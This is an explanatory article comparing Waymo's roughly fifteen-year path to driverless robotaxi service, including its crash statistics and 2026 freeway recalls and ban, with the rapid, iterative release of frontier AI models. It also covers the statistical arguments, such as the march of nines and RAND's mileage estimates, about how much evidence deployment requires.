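# Waymo's fifteen-year development and the release pace of frontier AI models

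## What is being compared, and who compares it?

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, which are self-driving cars that carry paying passengers. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Each car combines cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) with detailed maps and a few large neural networks. In earlier testing, the car carried a safety driver who could take over from the self-driving system. Today's public service is driverless, meaning nobody in the car can take over. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020. By March 2026 it was giving nearly 500,000 rides a week in 10 cities, according to Cheeky Pint's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*, a podcast interview with Waymo's co-chief executive. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster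 than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported 15 cities in August.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when it comes out. The best known are large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The developer trains a very large neural network on text and other data, trains it further to follow instructions, and then lets people use it over the internet. One model can translate a letter, write software and answer a question about tax, and the developer does not know in advance which of these a user will want. A model or a driving system counts as released once people outside the company can use it. Leading developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now release new models every few weeks or months. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Waymo, so it has both kinds of business.

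### Where the fifteen years come from

The "fifteen years" run from 2009 to 2024, when Waymo became a service in several cities. In early January 2025, TidBITS's *Waymo Robotaxis Offer a Glimpse of the Future of Driving* reported that Waymo offered rides across 315 square miles of Phoenix, 80 of Los Angeles and 55 of San Francisco, and planned to expand to Atlanta, Austin and Miami.

Other counts are just as defensible. The first public driverless rides came eleven years after the project began in 2009. Waymo spent the next four years on a staged release, in which a developer opens a system to a few users or places and widens access in steps. The project continued after 2024 and is now in its eighteenth year. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, from August 2026, gives the figure as "more than 15 years". The podcast's "20-year journey" must have started before Google's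 project, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, was sponsoring races between driverless cars.

Waymo's development has no obvious end point. In November 2026, the company temporarily restricted its freeway driving after a California ban, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

### Lead time, release interval and exposure

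Lead time is the time from a project's start, or from its first working prototype, to public service. Release interval is the time between one version and the next from the same developer. Neither determines the other. A newspaper's founders may spend three years raising money, hiring reporters and printing trial issues before the first edition goes on sale, then publish a new edition every morning. The newspaper's lead time is three years and its release interval is one day.

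Comparing Waymo's fifteen years with the few weeks between two language models sets the time it took to develop a product against the time between two versions of one. A language model released six weeks after its predecessor builds on years of earlier work. Waymo also kept changing its system during those fifteen years. Axios reports that it started with many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green, and gradually moved to fewer, larger ones.

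Calendar time also leaves out exposure, which is how much people use a system, measured in miles, rides, users or tasks. By this measure, Waymo was a small operation for most of its history. In January 2024 the latest figure for its cars was 7.1 million miles. In August 2026 the company put its driverless total at more than 200 million, so well over 90% of the driving came after the fifteen years were nearly over.

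The choice of unit matters even more for language models, whose adoption has been very fast when measured by number of users but unremarkable when measured by hours of use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a survey that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Most of them used it rarely, though, and their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

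### Iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing successive versions of a system and fixing the problems that use reveals in each. It is a stated principle at OpenAI, and the company's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the change of mind behind it. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do all the cognitive work a person can, to arrive in a sudden jump. That view justified treating each system with more caution than its abilities seemed to require, and OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. It now expects a continuous series of improving systems. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use the current one, so release helps safety.

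Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported that he also complained that OpenAI's post pushes the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This second complaint is about the burden of proof, and it applies directly to the comparison with Waymo, which kept its cars out of driverless service until the company itself judged them fit to drive alone.

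Yet Waymo also deploys iteratively. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a feedback loop in which better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which in turn improved the technology. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how much bigger each round could be than the one before. Waymo and chatbot companies both learn from use, but they differ in how large a step they are willing to take and in what happens to bystanders when a version fails.

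### Who draws the comparison

People compared AI to self-driving cars well before the current models existed, at first to make forecasts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quoted Chris Urmson, a former leader of Google's car project, who expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks used this to temper hopes for AGI. The comparison has proved a poor forecast, since language models have improved far faster than robotaxis have spread.

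In January 2024, Bloomberg Opinion columnist Dave Lee held Waymo up as a lesson for companies rushing ahead with AI, in a column that Advisor Perspectives reprinted. Waymo had just announced that it would soon send cars onto Phoenix freeways with no safety driver. Lee took its lead over its rivals as evidence that "a little caution can pay off." Waymo had chosen to develop only fully self-driving cars because its own tests showed that people behind the wheel of a partly automated car grow complacent and stop paying attention.

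Other companies moved sooner than Waymo. Tesla began rolling out Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in 2014, and a Washington Post investigation later logged 17 deaths and 736 crashes in which it had been a factor. An Uber test car with a distracted human driver killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, ran cars without a safety driver in San Francisco before Waymo did. It lost its testing permit after one of its cars dragged an injured woman 20 feet and the authorities determined that Cruise had withheld some of the footage. Lee contrasted this record with the three minor injuries Waymo's cars had caused in 7.1 million miles. Critics were then calling Google too slow and cautious in AI compared with Microsoft and OpenAI, and Lee's advice was to remember Waymo.

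Lee claimed only that the careful firm can end up ahead, not that an AI company should wait fifteen years. The evidence comes entirely from cars, where a crash happens at a specific time and place and investigators can usually work out whose vehicle was at fault.

Narayanan and Kapoor look at the same four companies and go further. They think that safety helped cause market success, and cite Cruise's lost licence as a large part of why it fell behind. Four firms are a small sample, and they are careful about how far they generalise the pattern. Harms are fairly easy to trace to a product in transport but extremely hard to trace with social media feeds, where competition pushed companies towards more aggressive recommendation algorithms. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble feeds. They also doubt that the pace of model releases matters much, because consequential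 uses will spread slowly whatever developers release.

*Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts newsletter essay on their argument, collects replies that people who expect faster change might make. Some skills, above all computer programming, may improve in the lab without field trials, and a system that becomes superhuman at programming may pick up general abilities that carry over to other work. AI may also adapt to a job, whereas employers had to rearrange jobs around older technologies. And a few reckless adopters may outcompete everyone else. The essay reduces the disagreement to a prediction that no fast path leads to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice about whether to keep safety measures when dropping them becomes tempting. Waymo's history is better evidence on the choice than on the prediction, because it shows what one company did when it could have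 gone faster.

Other writers focus more on reliability than on pace. In October 2025, The Atlantic quoted the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith contrasting Waymo's reliability with ChatGPT's. A Semafor column that month, prompted by the death of a San Francisco cat allegedly run over by a Waymo, argued that a single human death could shut the company down and that the rollout is slow because Google knows this. On this view, general-purpose models are not predictable enough to meet such a standard, and bigger data centres will not make them so. The claim about a single death is a guess, but a reasonable one given what happened to Cruise.

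Waymo drew the contrast itself in August 2026. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate, or produce confident errors. A chatbot user can ask again, but in a car "There is no click reboot or reload or refresh". Thirumalai's accompanying post, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), nevertheless puts the cars in the same technical family as chatbots. Waymo's larger models benefit from the scaling laws that drove progress in language models, by which performance rises with more data and computing power. Waymo adds a separate validation layer, which checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic law and acts as a backstop if a path breaks them.

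Waymo has an interest in this debate. Axios points out that the safety standards it recommends would favour a company with its head start, and that advances in AI could still open a faster path. Waymo's quarrel with Tesla is partly about iterative deployment, so the car industry has its own dispute over whether to release early and improve in public. Waymo calls the plan to evolve driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads the phrase as aimed at Tesla. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that cars which need human supervision will never naturally turn into robotaxis.

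### Who rejects it

New Geography's *Do Driverless Cars Hallucinate Electric Sheep?* dismisses the comparison because language models and autonomous vehicles are "very different things" that share the label of artificial intelligence. Fortune (2024) also called generative AI a totally different type of AI, and noted that car companies had been working through regulations to get permits long before chatbots drew most of the attention. The technical objection is weaker now that Waymo uses vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to make sense of scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. The regulatory objection holds up better, since OpenAI needed no permit to put ChatGPT online.

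The 2023 Interconnects newsletter essay *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* takes an intermediate position. It acknowledges that language models were already advancing faster than self-driving cars, but argues that the troubles of robotaxis in San Francisco were an early example of what any AI product faces once ordinary people have to live with it.

One can also accept the comparison but deny that Waymo's pace deserves copying. A 2017 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, cited by Semafor, found that deploying cars only slightly better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years compared with waiting for much better ones. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, estimates the possible saving at tens of thousands of lives a year and blames the delay partly on drivers' belief that they are above average.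 The calculation is much harder for a language model, because road deaths give a baseline for human drivers but nothing similar exists for the whole range of work that a general-purpose model might do.

### The question

By late summer 2026, discussion of pace had moved from columnists to the developers. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared an apparent August lull to the caution flag in a motor race, when nobody may overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. There were only plans that might have that effect, including one by the White House to vet frontier models before wide release. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "The idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd". Yet Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers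 increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

Waymo needed no such arrangement. It moved slowly while Cruise and Uber hurried, and it was still operating when their self-driving programs failed. A model developer that did the same would have to hold back its models while other companies, and other countries, kept releasing theirs. It is unclear whether frontier AI could be deployed as slowly as Waymo's cars under those pressures.

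## What did Waymo do between 2009 and 2026?

### From desert races to an empty driver's seat

Many of the engineers on Google's first self-driving team had taken part in the races that DARPA held between 2004 and 2007. No vehicle finished the first race, in March 2004. The best entry covered a little over seven miles of a course that ran about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert. Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a desert course of similar length, and a Stanford University team under Sebastian Thrun won. The last race, in November 2007, took place on the streets of a disused air base, where the cars had to obey traffic rules around other moving vehicles. Carnegie Mellon University won and Stanford came second. Thrun started Google's car project in January 2009 and recruited engineers from both teams, including Urmson from Carnegie Mellon and Dolgov from Stanford.

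Google's founders set the team a first goal of having the car drive ten 100-mile routes in California from end to end without its safety driver taking over. The team finished all ten in 2010. Public driverless service began ten years later. Counting lead time from the working prototype instead of from January 2009 shortens it by less than two years.

In 2014 the team showed a small two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. On October 20, 2015, one of these cars drove Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, through Austin, Texas, with nobody else on board. Waymo counts this as the first fully driverless ride on public roads. It was a demonstration for one chosen passenger, and ordinary customers couldn't order such a ride until five years later. In December 2016 Alphabet turned the project into a separate company, Waymo.

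| Date | Step | Since previous step | Since January 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | First driverless ride, Austin | 6 years 9 months | 6 years 9 months |
| December 2016 | Project becomes Waymo | 1 year 2 months | 7 years 11 months |
| April 2017 | Phoenix pilot opens, with safety drivers | 4 months | 8 years 3 months |
| December 2018 | Paid service in Phoenix, with safety drivers | 1 year 8 months | 9 years 11 months |
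| October 2020 | Driverless rides for the public in Phoenix | 1 year 10 months | 11 years 9 months |
| June 2024 | San Francisco opens to everyone | 3 years 8 months | 15 years 5 months |
| November 2024 | Los Angeles opens to everyone | 5 months | 15 years 10 months |
| March 2025 | Austin | 4 months | 16 years 2 months |
| June 2025 | Atlanta | 3 months | 16 years 5 months |
| January 2026 | Miami | 7 months | 17 years |
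| February 2026 | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | 1 month | 17 years 1 month |

### The Phoenix pilot

Waymo's first regular passengers lived in the south-eastern suburbs of Phoenix. From April 2017, residents of Chandler, Gilbert, Mesa and Tempe could apply to its early rider programme. Waymo picked a few hundred applicants, looking for a variety of everyday trips, and gave them an app for ordering free rides to work, school or the shops. Riders had to sign a confidentiality agreement. The cars were Chrysler minivans, each with a safety driver at the wheel.

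Waymo took three and a half years to remove the safety driver. In October 2017, six months into the pilot, it began sending some minivans around part of Chandler with nobody in the driver's seat, although an employee rode in the back. In December 2018, it launched a paid service called Waymo One in the same four suburbs, open only to people already in the pilot. The launch was a bigger commercial step than a technical one, because the safety drivers stayed but customers could now bring guests and talk about their rides in public.

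Waymo first offered rides with no employee in the car in the second half of 2019, to selected early riders who were still under the confidentiality agreement. In early 2020, 5% to 10% of the Phoenix service's 1,000 to 2,000 weekly rides were driverless, or roughly 50 to 200 a week. The pandemic stopped the service in March. When it resumed on October 8, 2020, about a year after the first driverless rides, every car was driverless. Existing customers could ride immediately, and the general public could within weeks.

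Waymo rarely relaxed two limits at once. In 2018 it began charging riders and dropped the secrecy but kept the safety drivers. When it removed the safety drivers in 2020, it also cut the service area to about 50 square miles, roughly half its previous size.

### After Phoenix

Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco slightly more than one full Phoenix pilot's length after it opened to the public in Phoenix. It repeated most of the same steps in San Francisco. It began carrying selected riders, with safety drivers in the cars, in August 2021. It gave driverless rides to its employees in March 2022 and to some members of the public later that year, and got state permission to charge for driverless rides at all hours in August 2023. It opened the service to everyone in June 2024 by dropping the waiting list.

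Waymo opened later cities much faster. In Los Angeles, it took eight months to go from the first free driverless rides for selected members of the public to opening the service to everyone. In Miami, Waymo removed the safety drivers in November 2025 and took its first public riders about two months later, in January 2026. The same step had taken three years in Phoenix. Waymo therefore spent most of its fifteen years on the first two cities.

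Sources differ on how many areas Waymo now serves. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gave 15 metropolitan areas in mid-November 2026, as The Star had in August. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) gave 13 operating areas and attributed the information to the company. Waymo often opens a new area to invited riders first, so the lower count may leave out two areas still at that stage, though this is a guess. One count may also combine places that the other lists separately.

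The number of rides is a better guide to exposure, and it grew from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 50,000 in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* extended that trend and concluded that Waymo could well reach a million a week by early 2026. In February 2026 Waymo was giving just over 400,000 and aimed to reach a million by the end of the year. A headline in The American Bazaar (2026) dates the 500,000 mark to March 30.

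Since then growth has been hard to see. In mid-November 2026 a Waymo spokesperson said the company was providing "over half a million trips each week", according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). This is only a lower bound, but Waymo would probably have given a higher figure if it were providing 700,000 rides a week. To meet its target, it would have to nearly double its weekly rides in about six weeks without using freeways.

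State data give a more exact figure for California. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported a record 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, after a sluggish summer. If the national total was then close to half a million a week, about seven rides in ten took place in California, and Phoenix and all the newer cities shared the rest. Waymo's rides are more concentrated than a map of its 13 or 15 areas suggests.

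Waymo's mileage also grew quickly. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reported that Waymo's safety data covered 127 million driverless miles through September 2025. The data covered 271 million through June 2026, so more than half of those miles were driven in the last nine months. From March to June 2026, the total rose by about 50 million miles, or a little under 4 million a week, but Waymo had already claimed over 4 million a week when the total was 170 million. Growth in its older cities seems to have levelled off that spring, though the data leave out the newest ones. Hubbard also notes that Waymo's cars now carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California, so mileage overstates how much people use the service.

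### How the cars compare with human drivers

Waymo regularly updates a comparison between its crash record and that of human drivers. The newest version covers 271 million miles: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo's crash data come from the reports that operators of self-driving cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo (2026) includes every crash in both counts, regardless of who was at fault.

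A mile in a city centre is riskier than a mile in a suburb, so the human crash rate depends on where the driving happens. The data files that Waymo (2025) published with an earlier version include what the company calls a dynamic benchmark, which weights the human crash rate by where Waymo's cars drove.

Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than the human benchmark. That is 55 fewer, which implies about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. They had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off (357 fewer), and Waymo gives the same percentage for crashes with any injury (841 fewer). Three serious crashes is a small enough number that luck could easily have made it larger, but even nine would have been 84% below the benchmark. The reduction in serious crashes has also stayed between 92% and 95% over the last three updates.

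Waymo produced these figures itself, but an outside study also found that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion human-driven miles in the same four cities. It counted crashes serious enough to require a police report. Waymo had 1.28 per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. This advantage is smaller than in Waymo's own figures, but the results are compatible because the study's measure includes many minor collisions. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin. Waymo had no public service there until 2025,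 so that result is probably based on relatively few miles.

Most criticism concerns the human average that Waymo is compared with. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo can also suspend service in a flood or a snowstorm, whereas the human average includes people who drive in those conditions. The average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars with poor brakes, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. In 2024, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested the objection about old cars with insurance claims from 25 million miles. Compared with only human-driven cars from recent model years, Waymo still had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury. The drivers of those newer cars could still include drunk or exhausted people, so the comparison doesn't resolve the objection about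 drivers.

The empty miles also bias the comparison. A Waymo on its way to a customer has no one on board to get hurt, not even a driver, which should lower its injury count however well it drives. The effect is probably not large, because airbag crashes depend much less on who is on board and show the same 82% reduction.

Deaths are too rare to show whether Waymo's fatality rate differs from that of human drivers. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, which would mean about three over the total distance Waymo has driven.

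The human benchmark also excluded freeways, where Waymo had its worst trouble of 2026. Waymo had stated early that year that the benchmark was for surface streets.

### The freeway reversal

Waymo's cars began driving Phoenix freeways with only employees on board in January 2024. Waymo opened freeway trips to paying customers 22 months later, in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. It later added them in Miami and Austin.

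On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a sign closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. The same thing happened there five more times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo describes these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles, all of its fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

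Waymo owns its cars, so a recall doesn't require customers to bring them to a garage. For this recall, it installed new software between June 16 and June 29. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones priority over other hazards and slowed a car down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could help more if a car entered a construction zone.

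Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on June 25, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return as news on July 29. Both dates could be right if Waymo started with a few cars and let customers back on freeways later.

By October the cars were entering closed lanes again. The new recall documents list eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In one case, three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter dates this to November 5, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* puts it in the following week, which better fits the three events of November 9. In early November another car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately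 slowing traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, and a video spread widely.

On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permits, barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both testing and passenger service. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite the corrections Waymo had made after May 18. The order became public on November 17. By then Waymo had also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. It continued testing on freeways with safety drivers and carrying passengers on surface streets.

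Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents and no car hit anything, but the DMV took away part of Waymo's permit because a road crew might have been hurt. A low crash rate on city streets did not address that risk. The DMV could do this without closing the whole service because a permit can allow some roads and exclude others.

On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. Rivers reports that each covers 4,488 vehicles and takes this to be the entire fleet, including both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. One recall concerns the closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly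 blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished correcting that fault on November 6.

The freeway fault is the more worrying of the two because it returned after Waymo had found it in use and corrected it within weeks. A fix involving school buses may also have failed. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, and Claims Journal notes that most of the violations came after the update. Iterative deployment depends on corrections that last, and Waymo's record on these two problems is poor.

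To return to California freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has not set a date for its decision. On November 30, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

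## Why did driverless service take more than a decade?

Public driverless service began ten years after Google's car completed its first ten test routes, so most of the delay came after the car could already drive well some of the time. Engineers who worked on such cars point to four causes: the reliability that driving requires, the rarity of the worst events, the AI available at the time, and the physical work of running cars in cities.

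### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in a Google car in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was close. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why it wasn't, with what he calls the march of nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, and Karpathy says each takes about as much work as the one before.

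| Trips without an error | Errors per thousand trips | Errors per week at 500,000 rides |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 50,000 |
| 99% | 10 | 5,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 500 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 50 |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 5 |

Raising the share of error-free trips from 99% to 99.999% cuts errors from one per hundred trips to one per hundred thousand. A passenger can't easily tell a 99% car from a 99.999% car. Someone who takes twenty rides in the 99% car has an 82% chance of seeing no error, so a flawless demonstration is weak evidence that a car is ready.

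Human drivers also set a high safety standard. Waymo estimates that, in the areas where it operates, they have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. They therefore drive 99.9996% of miles without one, which is five nines of reliability per mile. Waymo's own cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is six nines.

The gap between demonstration and product is well supported. Karpathy dates the first self-driving demonstrations to the 1980s, when a Carnegie Mellon truck drove itself on roads. Dolgov, whose company competes with Karpathy's former employer, describes the same pattern in *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024), an interview published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He says so many companies started on self-driving and so few remain because getting started is easy and the hard problems are in the last 0.0001%.

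The claim that each nine takes the same amount of work is much weaker. It is a rule of thumb from one engineer, Karpathy, who wasn't sure whether his five years at Tesla had produced two nines or three. If the rule held exactly, each nine would take about two years, and getting from 90% to 99.999% would take seven to ten. Waymo took about that long after 2010, but the match may be a coincidence, since Tesla was building a different system and Karpathy's count was rough.

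Later nines may also take more work, because engineers have to find an error before they can fix it, and each nine makes the remaining errors ten times rarer. At the 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week Waymo gave in early 2020, it would have encountered an error that occurs once in 100,000 rides about once every one or two years. At half a million rides a week, it would encounter that error about five times a week. Each nine could plausibly take the same amount of work only if the fleet keeps growing or engineers can find the errors some other way.

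### Rare events

Some errors come from situations that nobody thought to test. Dolgov recalls an early drive through morning fog in the mountains beyond Palo Alto, when a bucket appeared on the road ahead, then a shoe, and later a rusty bicycle. The car eventually caught up with a dump truck that was losing its load.

Waymo looks for such cases mainly in simulation. By August 2024 its cars had driven about 15 million miles with no human driver and tens of billions of simulated miles. Engineers can take one odd event and generate thousands of variations of it. Replaying recorded traffic doesn't work well because the recorded cars can't respond to the Waymo, as other drivers do in a closed-loop simulation. A separate AI program, which Waymo calls the Critic, reviews driving from the simulator and the road and flags bad driving for engineers to study. Building all this was a large project in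 itself, because a realistic simulator needs realistic models of pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers.

Deaths are so rare that test driving can hardly measure them. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated for the RAND Corporation how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles in a row is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. To be 95% confident that a car is no worse than human drivers, a tester needs a run so long that a car at the human rate would complete it only 5% of the time:

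(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

With F at 1.09 per 100 million, the numerator is about −3 and the denominator is −0.0000000109. Dividing them gives about 275 million miles without a death.

The rule of three gives the same result more quickly. When F is very small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so n is about 3/F. A tester who has seen no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand perfect trips, that limit is still about 3 failures per thousand. Showing 99.999% reliability at that confidence takes about 300,000 perfect trips. Waymo now gives that many rides in less than five days, but at its early 2020 rate it would have needed three to six years.

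Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The fleet would take twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Earlier in 2026, Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week, enough to cover the same distance in under 69 weeks.

Waymo has already driven that far. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put its total above 300 million miles in late October, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). But the test requires a run with no deaths, and Waymo's safety figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether it passed. Kalra and Paddock's more general formula would require about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two. Even a car twice as safe as the average human driver would have a 78% chance of failing the test, because it would probably have at least one death in 275 million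 miles.

Showing that a car is safer than human drivers can take far longer than showing that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock estimate that if a car's true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, a tester would need 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of detecting the difference and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Waymo would need more than fifty years to drive 11 billion miles at its present rate.

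Other engineers have disputed these numbers:

- Driverless Future, a blog, argued in 2016 that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths. That raises the 275 million miles to 291 million, which changes little.
- *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, objects that the estimates in billions rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure doesn't use the bell curve. The 5 billion figure does, but a car would have about 43 deaths over that distance, which is enough for the approximation to work. The objection matters more for a car that is far safer than human drivers. By an exact calculation, a car with 80% fewer deaths would have about an 87% chance of proving itself better than them within 580 million miles.
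- A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that RAND's method ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Developers already have evidence from design and testing before the car reaches the road, and the question should be how much the driving adds to it.

The same contributor notes that the calculation is strictly valid only if nothing, including the car, changes during the run. Waymo keeps changing its software, so the mileage count would strictly have to restart with each new version. Waymo pools the miles from all versions because splitting them would leave too few for reliable statistics.

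The RAND result is correct, but it doesn't explain why the public had to wait until 2020, because Waymo did not wait for that kind of proof. Even the equivalent test for injuries, which are about seventy times as common as deaths, requires 3.9 million miles without an injury. Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles more than two years after opening to the public in Phoenix. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) reports 7.14 million by the end of October 2023.

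The calculation does explain why Waymo had to develop other evidence for its readiness review, the internal decision that a version is safe enough to release. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had caused them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is weaker than a long record on the road, because someone has to choose which crashes to reconstruct and model how the other driver would react. But Waymo could collect it before it had many driverless cars.

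### Technology that arrived along the way

When Google's project began in 2009, its AI had, in Dolgov's words, "nothing in common" with what Waymo uses today. Engineers decided which visual features the software should look for. Around 2012, convolutional neural networks, which learn those features from examples, made the car much better at recognising objects in data from its cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo also tried them on other parts of driving, with limited success.

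Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, followed in 2017. They are good at predicting sequences. Dolgov explains that traffic resembles language because a pedestrian's next step depends on the last few steps and the whole scene, much as the next word depends on the sentence. Waymo used transformers to predict what other road users would do, plan the car's path and generate realistic traffic in simulation. More recently it added vision-language models, which bring general knowledge that driving data lacks.

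Each advance meant rebuilding part of the system. Waymo's ten lessons describe the early collection of specialised models as "modular spaghetti" that became impossible to maintain as the service grew. Larger models were a new difficulty because they have to run on a computer inside the car, so Waymo trains a very large model and then a smaller one to imitate it. Vision-language models are too slow to steer the car, so a faster system controls it while they supply hints about unusual scenes.

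Patel suggested to Karpathy that a big fraction of the decade was spent waiting for better AI. Self-driving teams had to solve basic perception and common sense themselves, whereas developers today get much of both from existing models. On this view, deploying AI in a new field should be like bringing Waymo to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was only partly persuaded, because current models still make mistakes and have gaps that someone must fill.

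The dates partly support Patel. Waymo opened its Phoenix pilot five years after the 2012 advance and removed the safety drivers three years after transformers appeared. A team with the AI of 2009 might never have achieved driverless service. But Waymo opened to the public before modern vision-language models existed, so the most recent AI can't have been necessary for a first service. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the time went into inventing the technology and how much into making it reliable, and the two overlapped.

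### Cars, maps and cities

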